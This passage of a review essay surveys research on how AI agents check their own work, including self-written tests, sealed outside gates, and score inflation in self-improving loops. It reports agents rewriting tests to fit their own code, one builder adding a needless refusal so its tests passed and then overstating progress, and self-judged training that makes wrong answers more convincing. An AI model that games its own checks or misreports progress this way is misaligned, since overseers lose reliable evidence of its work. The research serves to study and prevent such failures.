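A shared prompt can also make copies' errors correlate. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined whether one model's errors on different questions rise and fall together. He found no detectable pattern when answers were drawn independently, but one appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. By analogy, if every copy in a harness reads the same instructions, one misleading line could cause errors throughout a run, on top of those that come from the weights.

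Tieman and Markou argue that diversity should include everything that shapes a system's output: the model, instructions, memory, tools, harness code and history. They tested only bare models, so their results don't show how much a different harness would help. Personas gave the medical copies a different outlook but no new information about the patient. A checker that can run the bug-fixer's patch gets evidence the bug-fixer may not have had, and I expect that to matter far more than telling the checker to act as a skeptical reviewer.

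### An error in the model's own words

Whether a model catches a mistake also depends on where the mistake appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models problems with a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. In one condition, Tsui wrote the error into the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the other, Tsui put the same error, word for word, in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. If a model corrects the error only when it is in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain why the model misses it in its own reply.

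Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of problems where the model still reaches the right final answer. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that were not trained to reason at length. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Because the errors were planted and the measure compares two situations, the figure is not the share of their own mistakes that models overlook.

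Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections of errors reduced it by 76.0%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though most of the examples weren't about mathematics. Ordinary training conversations rarely show a speaker noticing a mistake partway through and correcting it, so models may not have learned to do this.

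Reasoning models, which do learn from such examples, had little or no blind spot. Many of today's agents run on reasoning models, so this weakness probably affects them less than the average suggests. It also differs from the self-attribution bias in the previous section, which affects how a model rates its finished work.

A fresh copy that receives the work in a user's message avoids the blind spot, but it still has the same knowledge. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models in user messages. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that share. The same model missed roughly nine in ten or more on a second look, although asking it directly to search for errors might have helped it catch more.

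Giving the copy the whole conversation could make the problem worse. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes in a conversation can make a model fail problems it usually solves. GPT-4.1's success rate on a spatial puzzle presented on its own hardly predicted its success rate after errors in its earlier replies (the correlation was 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correlation was 0.52, so good performance without the errors offered more protection against them, though far from complete.

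### When a check is worth having

A checker can be accurate and still useless. If the bug-fixing agent is right 95% of the time, a checker that approves everything is also right 95% of the time, and it never stops a faulty patch. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure how much a checker improves the final result. They imagine that a model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one, and define

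verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

Suppose 60 of the agent's 100 patches work. One checker accepts 54 of the working patches and 18 of the 40 faulty ones. Of the 72 patches it accepts, 75% work, so the verifier gain is 15 percentage points. Another checker, which misses the same kinds of mistakes as the agent, accepts 54 working patches and 36 faulty ones. Only 60% of the patches it accepts work, the same share as without a checker, so the gain is zero.

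Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models gained least when they checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked those of other models in the same family, and most when they checked those of a different family. Better problem-solvers were no better at improving their own results by checking, and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a model in the same family. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from a different model when the two models tended to produce similar solutions.

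Part of the reason may be that strong models have already checked their work. A model that missed a mistake in one check is likely to miss it in another. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The comparison between families isn't entirely fair, though. A strong model checking its own answers has little to correct, because most of them are already right. When it checks a weaker model from another family, it has more errors to correct, and they may be easier to spot. As in the earlier one-sided comparisons of designers, it is hard to separate the skill of each model from the match between them.

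In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini may have a blind spot for its own mistakes, or its errors may just have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs. More encouragingly, all three models usually judged a larger share of their own proof steps correctly than they had written correctly.

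The kind of task also matters. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that require factual knowledge. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid against the rules. Factual answers have no such rules to check them against. In the earlier date library example, a copy of the bug-fixer that only rereads the patch won't catch the time-zone error, but running the patch against a trustworthy test might.

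### One designer, similar designs

Shared habits can also limit what a designer proposes. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) studied systems like Meta Agent Search, in which one model writes a series of agents. The experiments varied which earlier designs the model could read: all of them, only the seven hand-written agents it started with, or the seven best so far.

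The designer did worse when it read the full archive. On test questions from four benchmarks, the chosen agents averaged 52.2% when the designer read everything, 55.9% when it read only the starting agents, and 55.2% when it read the best seven. The best starting agent averaged 49.0%. Weak designs in an archive may still contain useful ideas, as the earlier finding showed they can, but a designer that has to read every old design may not pick them out.

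El and colleagues then compared which questions each agent answered correctly. These sets of questions overlapped heavily, and more so when the designer built on the best seven agents than when it always worked from the starting agents. This measure makes successful agents look alike, since two agents that answer almost everything correctly must overlap, but a second measure that also counts shared failures showed similar trends.

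El and colleagues emphasize that such agents can't make up for each other's weaknesses. If one agent were good at arithmetic and another at reading, a harness could send each question to the better one, but this doesn't help when the agents have the same strengths. The similarity probably narrows the search for better designs too. A loop may score 30 new agents and get little information from most of them if they are variations on one idea.

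The designer may not cause all of this overlap, because the executor, the model that answers the questions inside each agent, also limits what the agent can do. To separate the two influences, researchers could have several unrelated models design agents for the same executor. If agents from different designers overlapped much less than agents from one designer, adding a second designer would widen the search. If they overlapped just as much, the executor would be the more likely cause.

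## What happens when a system writes the tests that judge it?

When a model reviews a patch written by another copy of itself, it may repeat that copy's mistake if it only reads the code. Running the patch can expose the mistake, but this requires a test and a decision about what the correct result is. In many agent systems, the model that wrote the code provides both.

Suppose a company asks the bug-fixing agent to correct its billing program, which should add a late fee "after 30 days". The company means from day 31 onward, but the agent takes the phrase to include day 30 and changes the program to match. It then writes a *self-authored test*, which is a test that a system writes to judge its own work. The test checks that an invoice exactly 30 days old gets the fee, and it passes.

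The agent tested the case where a mistake was most likely and reported the result truthfully, so it hasn't cheated. But the test compares the program with the agent's reading of the request, so it can only catch failures to carry out that reading. Fifty more tests based on the same reading would also pass, and they would give the company more reason to trust a program that overcharges its customers.

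### Tests written after the code

An agent can add to the problem by consulting its own code when it writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models solve short Python tasks ten times each and collected the wrong solutions. They dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests and kept the one that failed the fewest for each task, so the remaining faults were fairly subtle. Models then wrote tests for these faulty programs. A test counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

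Tests caught 25% of the faults when a model wrote them in a new conversation, from the task description alone, but about 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty program. All five models did worse in the second case, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

The models had the description in that conversation too, but it seems to have had little influence once they could see the code. In a separate comparison, tests based on both the code and the description caught 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Tests based on the description alone caught 13.2 points more than tests based on both. Asking the models to reason step by step, to summarize the code first, or to check their tests with a series of questions did not close the gap.

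To catch a fault, a test has to run the program on an input that triggers the fault and expect the right answer. Tests based on the description alone caught the most faults, although in many cases they triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than the other tests. The other tests apparently triggered the fault but expected the faulty result, like the test for a fee on day 30. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected answers directly, but neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explains the difference.

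The models tested were mostly small ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the exercises were short. Even when the models weren't shown the code, their tests missed three quarters of the faults. They may have missed some because they misread the task in the same way as the program's author, and others because the researchers chose subtle faults.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

A self-improving system can rewrite its tests many times, and each rewrite can introduce errors. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using programs that play Atari video games. Each run starts with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, a model reads the program, the tests and their results, then submits new versions of the program and tests. The new tests produce a self-score between 0 and 1, typically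 the share of tests that the program passes.

The researchers also measured how well the final program played, and never told the model the result. This deployment score is the average over 30 complete games, with changes the model didn't know about, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous action. An ordinary program, the executor, plays the games rather than the model, so the study isolates the effect of self-written tests from any effect of a model running inside a harness it designed.

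Seven models each worked on five games, and all 35 final self-scores were 0.70 or higher. Yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5 ended with a self-score of 1.00 in every game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, its programs averaged 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. In Seaquest, its program scored zero, while random play earns about 68 points.

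The two scores measure different things. A self-score of 1.00 means only that the program passed every test in the file, and a program could do that and still play at a modest level. The models were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't write tests for the hidden changes. But those changes seem unlikely to explain the results in Pong, where six of the seven models finished with programs that lost every point.

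Guo and colleagues describe two ways a run can fail. In some runs, the model never found a good way to play, but its tests already passed, so it had no sign that anything was missing. In others, it found a good way to play and then lost it in later edits. One DeepSeek-V4-Flash run on Breakout reached 17.6 points, dropped to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the share of tests passed stayed near 100%. The model rewrote the tests along with the program, so the tests could come to fit whatever the newest program did.

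Allowing the model only to strengthen its tests didn't help, and neither did requiring each new program to beat a trivial baseline. With either restriction, four of the six models in this comparison ended up with worse Breakout programs than with no restriction. A model can write stricter tests that cover the wrong situations, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while being worse than the program it replaces.

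### A limit on self-produced evidence

It is natural to think that a cleverer rule could get more out of the same tests. Guo and colleagues give a bound on how far any such rule can go. Call a change harmful if it makes the program worse in real use, and harmless otherwise. A gate is any rule for accepting or rejecting changes. Let α be the share of harmless changes that the gate rejects and β the share of harmful changes that it accepts. Then

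α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently harmless and harmful changes look on the evidence available to the gate. It is the largest difference, across all possible observations, between how likely an observation is after a harmless change and how likely it is after a harmful one. An observation might be "all tests passed" or "at least two tests failed".

Suppose harmless changes pass all their self-written tests 95% of the time, harmful changes pass them 90% of the time, and the gate has no other evidence. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.05, so the gate's two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. The simplest rule, accepting whatever passes, reaches that minimum because it rejects 5% of the harmless changes and accepts 90% of the harmful ones. A gate that ignored the tests and flipped a coin would have error rates adding up to 1, so no rule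 based only on these tests can do much better than the coin.

The bound allows for better self-written tests than these. If harmful changes failed them 80% of the time, TV would be 0.75 and the tests would be quite useful. Likewise, an outside check helps only if harmful and harmless changes tend to get different results on it. Researchers therefore have to measure how much self-written tests reveal in a particular system.

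### A sealed outside check

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is called SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The model goes on writing programs and tests, and can still use the tests to find bugs, but they no longer decide which program survives. Instead, the harness runs the old and the new program on a fixed set of hidden games. These games are separate from the ones that measure the final deployment score. If *b* is the old program's average score and *c* the new one's, the harness accepts the new program when

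*c* ≥ *b* − max(δ, ρ|*b*|)

The last term is an allowance for noise, with a fixed minimum δ and a proportional part ρ. If the allowance were 10% and the old program scored 20, the new one would need at least 18. After a rejection, the harness keeps the old program and tests. The model is told only whether the harness accepted its change, not the scores or which games the harness used.

The table shows the results on Breakout. The "self-test gate" also restores the old version after a rejection, but it relies on the model's own tests. In the last column, the model received the hidden scores. Each entry is the average of three runs with different random seeds, followed by half the difference between the best and worst runs.

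| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | exceeded time limit | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
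| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six averages are higher with SEAL than without protection, but scores vary widely between runs. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart. Since its three runs averaged 35.1, the worst can't have scored more than about 18, which is below Doubao's average without protection. The result for Gemini is much firmer, since even its worst run with SEAL must have beaten its best run without it. In three other games, SEAL improved nine of twelve averages and left two unchanged, though some of the improvements are tiny compared with the differences between runs.

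It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from outside evidence. Some conditions in the table gave the model more attempts than others, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with the same number of attempts in each condition. Four models averaged 7.7 points without protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The self-test gate, which relies on the model's own tests, thus achieved about four fifths of SEAL's improvement. In the table, the same four models average 7.5, 10.1 and 18.3, so the gate achieves only about a quarter of SEAL's improvement.

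Both gates keep the working version until a replacement passes, and in the smaller comparison this seems to have mattered most. All three conditions reached similar peak scores, but without a gate the final program scored 6.9 points below the best one in its run, compared with about half a point under either gate. Where an outside check isn't practical, a system may still gain a good deal from making its working version harder to overwrite.

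A sealed check can also be wrong, because it uses a limited number of games. In one DeepSeek run, the harness accepted a program that raised the hidden score from 12.7 to 14.2, while the deployment score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates. The allowance for noise could also let losses accumulate, because each new program has to match only the current one, not the best so far. If five programs in a row each lost 10%, the harness would accept all five, and the last would have 59% of the original score.

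### Agents that build other agents

Video games are unusually easy to audit because they have scores. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gave models a job closer to designing a harness for a company. A model has to build an agent for one of seven kinds of work, such as checking invoices, reviewing contracts or serving bank customers. It starts with a vague request and can question a simulated business user, who reveals details only when asked. In the main set-up, the model also writes its own test cases and scoring method, and uses them to improve the agent before handing it over. The researchers then score the finished agent on separate cases that the model never had access to.

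Of 132 builds, 86 reached 99% or more on the builder's own evaluation, after two or three rounds on average. In 26 of those, the first version did so, which left the builder nothing to improve. The builders' evaluations had a median of only 7.5 cases. GPT-5.5 reached the top of its own evaluation in 18 of 21 builds, but its agents averaged only 24.4% on the researchers' cases. Claude Opus 5 reached the top in 15 of 21 builds, and its agents averaged 58.3%. Both averages count builds that produced no usable agent as zero.

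One of GPT-5.5's builds for the bank is a real version of the late-fee example. The builder assumed that the agent couldn't look up customers by name or email address, although the bank's system had tools for both. It wrote five test scenarios, one of which rewarded the agent for asking for a customer number instead. To do better on that scenario, the builder programmed the agent to refuse any other kind of lookup. The agent's score on the builder's own tests rose from 0.785 to 0.976 and then to 1.0, and the builder concluded that there was nothing left to fix. The agent succeeded in 5 of the researchers' 97 cases. The refusal ended at least two of the failed conversations, but nobody has shown how many of the other failures it caused.

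Builders often lacked the information to write better tests. The best model, Claude Opus 5, drew out 65% of the requirements that the simulated user could reveal, while people doing the same job drew out 83%. When Srivastava and colleagues removed the user and gave the builders the full specification, average scores rose by 7 to 20 points in all four comparisons, although they didn't test whether this exceeded the ordinary variation between builds. Builders also gave up testing easily. In a separate trial, the user suggested skipping the evaluation, and the builder didn't defend it in any of the six cases where the researchers could judge its reaction.

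Self-written evaluations can still match the direction of change in an outside evaluation. For Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers compared the builder's score on its own evaluation with their score at 24 steps of improvement, excluding builds that started at the top of their own evaluation. When both scores moved, they moved the same way in 10 of 11 steps. In six other steps, the builder's score rose and the researchers' score stayed the same. Over a whole build, the builder's score rose by an average of 16.9 points and the researchers' by 3.2, about a fifth as much. In the only invoice-checking step, the builder reported a gain of 54.9 points, but the researchers' score showed no gain.

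A builder could often use these scores to choose the better of two versions, but they would overstate its progress about fivefold. Bad test-writing may not account for all of the exaggeration, because repeatedly adjusting an agent to do better on the same eight cases raises its score on those cases more than on new ones, even when someone else wrote the tests.

The whole procedure of self-evaluation and improvement also had no detectable effect on the final result. In the researchers' own harness, Opus 5's agents scored 9.4 points lower with the procedure than without it; in Claude Code, they scored 2.9 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only three builds per task and setting, a moderate benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

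The builder in AppSci-Bench designed each agent and wrote the evaluation, but Srivastava and colleagues don't say which model powered the finished agents. AppSci-Bench therefore can't show what happens when the same model designs, powers and judges an agent.

### Deciding when the work is done

Even an agent that isn't trying to improve itself uses its own tests to decide when to stop. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) followed ten coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, through sequences of 20 requests on real software projects. Each request started from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests from the projects' developers checked each submission, and the agents did not see the results.

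The agents tended to submit once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance that the work contained a mistake. On average, they finished only 51% of the sequences with all the hidden tests passing. Even Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models, finished 67%, so the weakness isn't confined to small or old models.

Asking models to review code instead of writing tests for it didn't solve the problem. When they judged whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. They weren't told who wrote the code, so favoritism based on a label can't explain the poor result.

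A very small amount of outside information did help. In one variant, after each failed request, the agent received only a notice that verification had failed and had one chance to make a repair. This raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. However, the share of sequences in which a repair or later change broke a previously passing test also rose by 3 to 9 points.

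Agents fixed a tenth to a third of their mistakes after the bare message, and a quarter to a half when it also named the failing test. The extra detail helped, whereas revealing the hidden scores in the Atari experiment never raised the average and sometimes lowered it. This is possibly because SEAL uses the same hidden games in every round, so a model that knows the scores can tune its program to those games. Cuadron and Gupta instead gave the agent details about a fault in one particular request, which it could use to repair that fault.

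### Does the test writer have to be a different model?

In a study of software repairs, *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no sign that tests from a different model catch more faults than tests from the model that wrote the code. They should catch more if shared misunderstandings are the main danger. The repairs adapt programs to updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite. Some updates make the old program stop with an error, while others let it run but may change what it returns, such as "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH". In the main experiments, a model repairs the program by choosing among ready-made pieces of code. A gate then decides whether to release the repair, and running it on hidden inputs shows whether it was right.

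The share of wrong repairs that the gate released depended heavily on the test inputs. A gate that used only typical inputs released 41.0% of all possible wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, which the researchers wrote after reading the release notes, cut this to 6.5%. Up to three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, a cheap commercial model that had seen the release notes but not the program, cut it from 41.0% to 7.0%.

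Models also wrote test inputs for their own repairs before making the repairs. This reduced the number of wrong repairs released for all four models, for example from 71 to 47 in 456 attempts by gpt-oss-20b. None of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the researchers' single test input, the number of wrong repairs released for gpt-oss-20b fell to 8.

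To separate skill from independence, Chen and colleagues applied each model's tests to every model's repairs, using the 21 tasks for which all four models had written valid tests. A model's own tests let through no more of its wrong repairs than other models' tests did. Tests from GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the four, worked best. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing other results, and they present it only as a description of four models with one prompt. Results from the larger data set also suggest that skill matters. When the gate used all of a model's valid test inputs, it let through 5.4% of all possible wrong repairs with GPT-5.6-luna's tests and 24.0% with those of Qwen3-8B, the weakest model.

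Another comparison in the same study, however, shows what we would expect if a model's tests shared its blind spots. Qwen3.6-35B's own tests let through 10.0% of all possible wrong repairs, but 32.6% of the wrong repairs that Qwen actually chose. GPT-5.6-luna's tests were about as good as Qwen's on all possible wrong repairs, letting through 7.0%, but they let through only 5.4% of the ones Qwen chose. The same pattern might also arise if Qwen failed to write usable tests for the tasks it found hardest, a problem that the analysis of 21 tasks removes.

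The experiment also protected the tests from two of the dangers described above. The models wrote their tests before the repairs, so no faulty code could mislead them. They also supplied only the inputs, and the correct outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the software. In the late-fee example, the agent would choose to test a 30-day-old invoice, and a trusted older program would calculate that no fee was due. The agent's misreading couldn't affect the expected answer, and its skill as a test writer would lie only in choosing the right invoice to test.

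The models could still misread the requirement when they labeled each of their inputs by whether the old output was still correct. They often wrongly labeled the old output incorrect for the inputs that exposed the effects of the update. When the gate dropped the inputs with this label, the share of wrong repairs that passed GPT-5.6-luna's tests rose from 5.4% to 15.3%. Using all the inputs had the small drawback that the gate blocked about 3% of the correct repairs.

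Given these results, it is reasonable to let a capable model propose test inputs for its own code if it does so before writing the code and something else supplies the correct outputs. Many tasks have no trusted older program that can supply them. In a further experiment, models wrote whole programs and stated the expected outputs of their tests themselves. Nine of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs passed the model's own tests, and the researchers' single input caught eight of them. GPT-5.6-luna wrote fewer wrong programs, but they were harder to catch. The researchers' input missed 48.1% of those that ran without errors.

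## Why does a rising score not prove that a system improves itself?

Suppose the company's engineers, instead of the bug-fixing agent, now write the tests and work out the correct answers. The agent spends a month rewriting its harness, its score on these tests rises from 50% to 65%, and the company announces that it has a self-improving agent. The tests are sound, but the announcement could mean several things, and the score is evidence for few of them.

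*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* separates five claims that people make about such systems. The last two concern the designer, which the paper calls the improver.

| Claim | What it means for the bug-fixer | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final version fixes more bugs than the first | An audit of both versions with the same budget |
| Accumulating gains | Performance keeps rising from round to round | The same audit repeated at scheduled rounds |
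| Repeatable gains | Starting again from the first version leads to improvement again | Audits of at least two independent runs of the whole loop |
| Better designer | A later version makes better changes than an earlier one did | A swap test |
| Compounding | The designer's advantage itself keeps growing | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

In a *swap test*, an earlier and a later designer each get the same starting system and budget, and an audit compares the systems they produce.

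Some of these claims can be true without the others. A loop whose designer never changes can satisfy the first three, and many useful systems work this way. Scores can also level off because few fixable bugs remain, even as the designer gets better. The company needs evidence only for the claims it makes, but "self-improving" suggests at least the fourth. A rise from 50% to 65% doesn't establish even the first.

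### The best of a hundred noisy scores

The first claim can fail because the loop keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose the designer makes 99 proposals and none of them changes how well the agent really works. Each version's score is its true performance plus some random error. If the loop switches to a new version whenever it scores higher than the current one, it will still accept some of these useless changes. Proposal number *i* gets in only if it has the highest of the *i* + 1 scores so far. Since only luck separates the versions, the chance of that is 1/(*i* + 1), and the expected number of accepted changes is

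1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The reported score can rise even when the system has not improved. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good versions scores on average 2.51σ above its true level. For an agent with an even chance of fixing each of 280 bugs, σ is roughly 3 percentage points, so the expected reported gain is about 7.5 points, although the true gain is zero.

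The inflation in the winner's score depends on how many versions the loop scores, though it grows slowly with that number. With 999 useless proposals, the expected gain in score would be about 9.7 points. Testing the winner on new bugs removes the inflation, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over. A sealed check removes it only as long as the loop doesn't also use that check to pick winners.

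The calculation is a point of comparison, not an exact correction to subtract. Versions that attempt the same tasks may share some of their luck, which changes the result. If they shared all of it, the loop would accept nothing. Researchers can measure the inflation in their own loop by running it with shuffled scores or with proposals that cannot help. There is also some evidence of the effect in practice. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites Athanor, a system that automates research on training models. Its developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

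*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run of AIDE², a system that closely matches the invented example. A designer made 99 proposals for rewriting an agent that does machine-learning research. The loop accepted seven of them, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The grade comes from data that the agent never sees while it works, but it is still a development score because the loop uses the grade to choose among versions.

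Two further runs accepted two and four changes, which brings the average over the three runs to 4.3, about the number that a loop would accept if every proposal were useless. The grade in the main run rose by 7.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but selection alone could produce that rise if the noise were 3 points. So neither the number of accepted changes nor the rise in the grade shows that the agent improved.

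Srikanth and colleagues have better evidence than a rising score. They tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run, including programming contests and a weather-forecasting problem. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four. It also matched or beat an agent that engineers at their company, Weco, had developed over two years. These results are fairly strong evidence that the run produced a better agent.

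The outside benchmarks give weaker support to the next two claims. Between steps 47 and 85, the loop accepted two more changes and the development score rose. But the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks, so the later gains did not carry over consistently. All the agents in this comparison came from a single run out of three, so it doesn't show that a rerun would produce a better agent again.

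Besides noise, a development score can overstate improvement because the harness has become specialized to the tasks that guide the search. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, gained about 42 points on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, the same harness gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other sets of software repairs. Those gains are substantial, but only a quarter to a third as large. Researchers also tested RRSI, another system that rewrites its harness, without its safeguards against overfitting. Its development score reached 92.8, the highest of any version, while its average on unfamiliar tasks stayed within a point of the original harness's.

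### An audit that shares the judge's bias

Testing on new tasks removes the luck of selection, but not an error that the development judge and the auditor share. Suppose a model judges whether the bug-fixer's patches are easy to maintain, and it gives too much credit for long comments. If every version gets the same extra credit, the comparison isn't affected. But a designer that reads the judge's verdicts may instruct the executor to write longer comments, which would give later versions more undeserved credit than earlier ones.

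Let *b* be the credit that a version gets from this bias, and let λ be the share of the bias that the auditor has too. If the auditor's other errors average out to zero, then

expected audited gain = true gain + λ × (increase in *b*)

Suppose the bug-fixer has really improved by 2 points and *b* has increased by 5, so the development score rises by 7. An auditor with unrelated errors (λ = 0) would report a gain of 2 on average, while one with λ = 0.8 would report 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. In the second case, the company would see an audit on new tasks confirm six of the seven points, with no sign that four of those six were false.

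Choosing an auditor from another company doesn't guarantee that λ is zero, since different models can share a bias toward long comments. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to that bias, such as the result of running the program or expert labels, because agreement between the two judges doesn't reveal it.

In an experiment reported in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. Acting as judge, the same model accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one. It then trained on pairs of its own answers to favor the kind it had accepted. Zhou separately checked the model's answers to 1,319 other problems against the correct numbers, which the model never saw in either role. Over the training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72%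 to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Zhou froze several judges and measured the share of wrong answers that each accepted before and after. The wrong answers had become more convincing, and other models also accepted more of them.

| Judge | Before | After | Increase relative to Qwen3-4B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.8 |
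| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |

All these answers were wrong, so every increase is spurious. The last column gives a rough estimate of λ for wrong answers. Llama would have been the best auditor of the four, but even with Llama, an evaluator would have seen false progress on these answers. A panel of Qwen, Gemma and Llama that accepted answers only unanimously still accepted 65% of the wrong ones on average.

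The choice of reward caused the inflation. When Zhou kept the training method but rewarded correct answers, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The gap can also grow without training. In another experiment, a model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself to pick one. For a single program, its approval rate was 20 points above the share that passed the tests. For the pick of 16, the gap was 59 points, though the share that passed had risen only from 27% to 29%, because the most convincing program was rarely better than the rest.

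In the mathematics experiment, Zhou had the model answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, which kept its accuracy unusually low. This left room for a large gap, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. In a run with full reasoning, where accuracy started at 84%, the gap was only 9 points. The result also varied by chance. When Zhou used Gemma instead, as both the model in training and the judge, acceptance rates became inflated in three runs out of five.

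One change to the judge's procedure nearly removed the problem. Qwen still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample when told to recompute the answer before judging. Requiring it to write down its own answer before it used the one it was judging cut this to 1.2%. Qwen could solve these problems when it reasoned them through, but the supplied answer seems to have led it to agree. The procedure needs a judge that can do the task, and a small judge did slightly worse with the procedure on the programming problems. In the mathematics experiments, the procedure also needed answers that the judge could match exactly, and a question such as which of two harnesses is better has no such answer.

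The standard can also change, as in the Atari experiment, where models rewrote their tests every round. In a milder example from AIDE², one task's scoring script failed every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues found it interesting that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But a repair like this could also raise an agent's score without improving its research.

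AIDE² provides some evidence that choosing agents by a numerical score doesn't always favor those that game scores. On a separate set of tasks, the agents sped up small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers tested whether each speedup held up in real use. The failure rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one.

### Separating the designer from the system

The third problem remains even with a perfect audit. In an ordinary run, the designer and the system it works on change together. Suppose version 1 of the bug-fixer redesigns itself and gains 10 points, and version 5 later redesigns itself and gains 4. The run fills in only two cells of this invented table:

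| | Starting from version 1 | Starting from version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1 as designer** | 10 | ? |
| **Version 5 as designer** | ? | 4 |

The smaller gain doesn't prove that the designer got worse, because version 5 may have had less left to fix. Version 5 is the better designer if it could have added 14 points to version 1, and the worse one if it could have added only 7. A designer that never improved could also produce growing gains by reaching a version that is easier to improve.

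Running the whole loop again would measure the 10 and the 4 more precisely but leave the other two cells empty. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* proves this more generally. If the state of the system fully determines which designer works on it, ordinary runs can't show whether changing the designer makes any difference, no matter how many there are. This condition is strict, and random variation might break it by leading two runs to the same system with different designers, which would provide some of the missing information. But a system that edits its designer only through the changes it keeps comes close to meeting the condition.

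A swap test fills in a missing comparison by having different designers redesign the same system. For the bug-fixer, engineers would make two copies of version 1, have version 1 redesign one and version 5 the other, and audit the results. The copies must be identical, since two systems with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve. Suppose systems A and B both score zero, and any designer would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If engineers tested one designer on A and another on B, the second would appear better by 0.7, even though the two are equally good.

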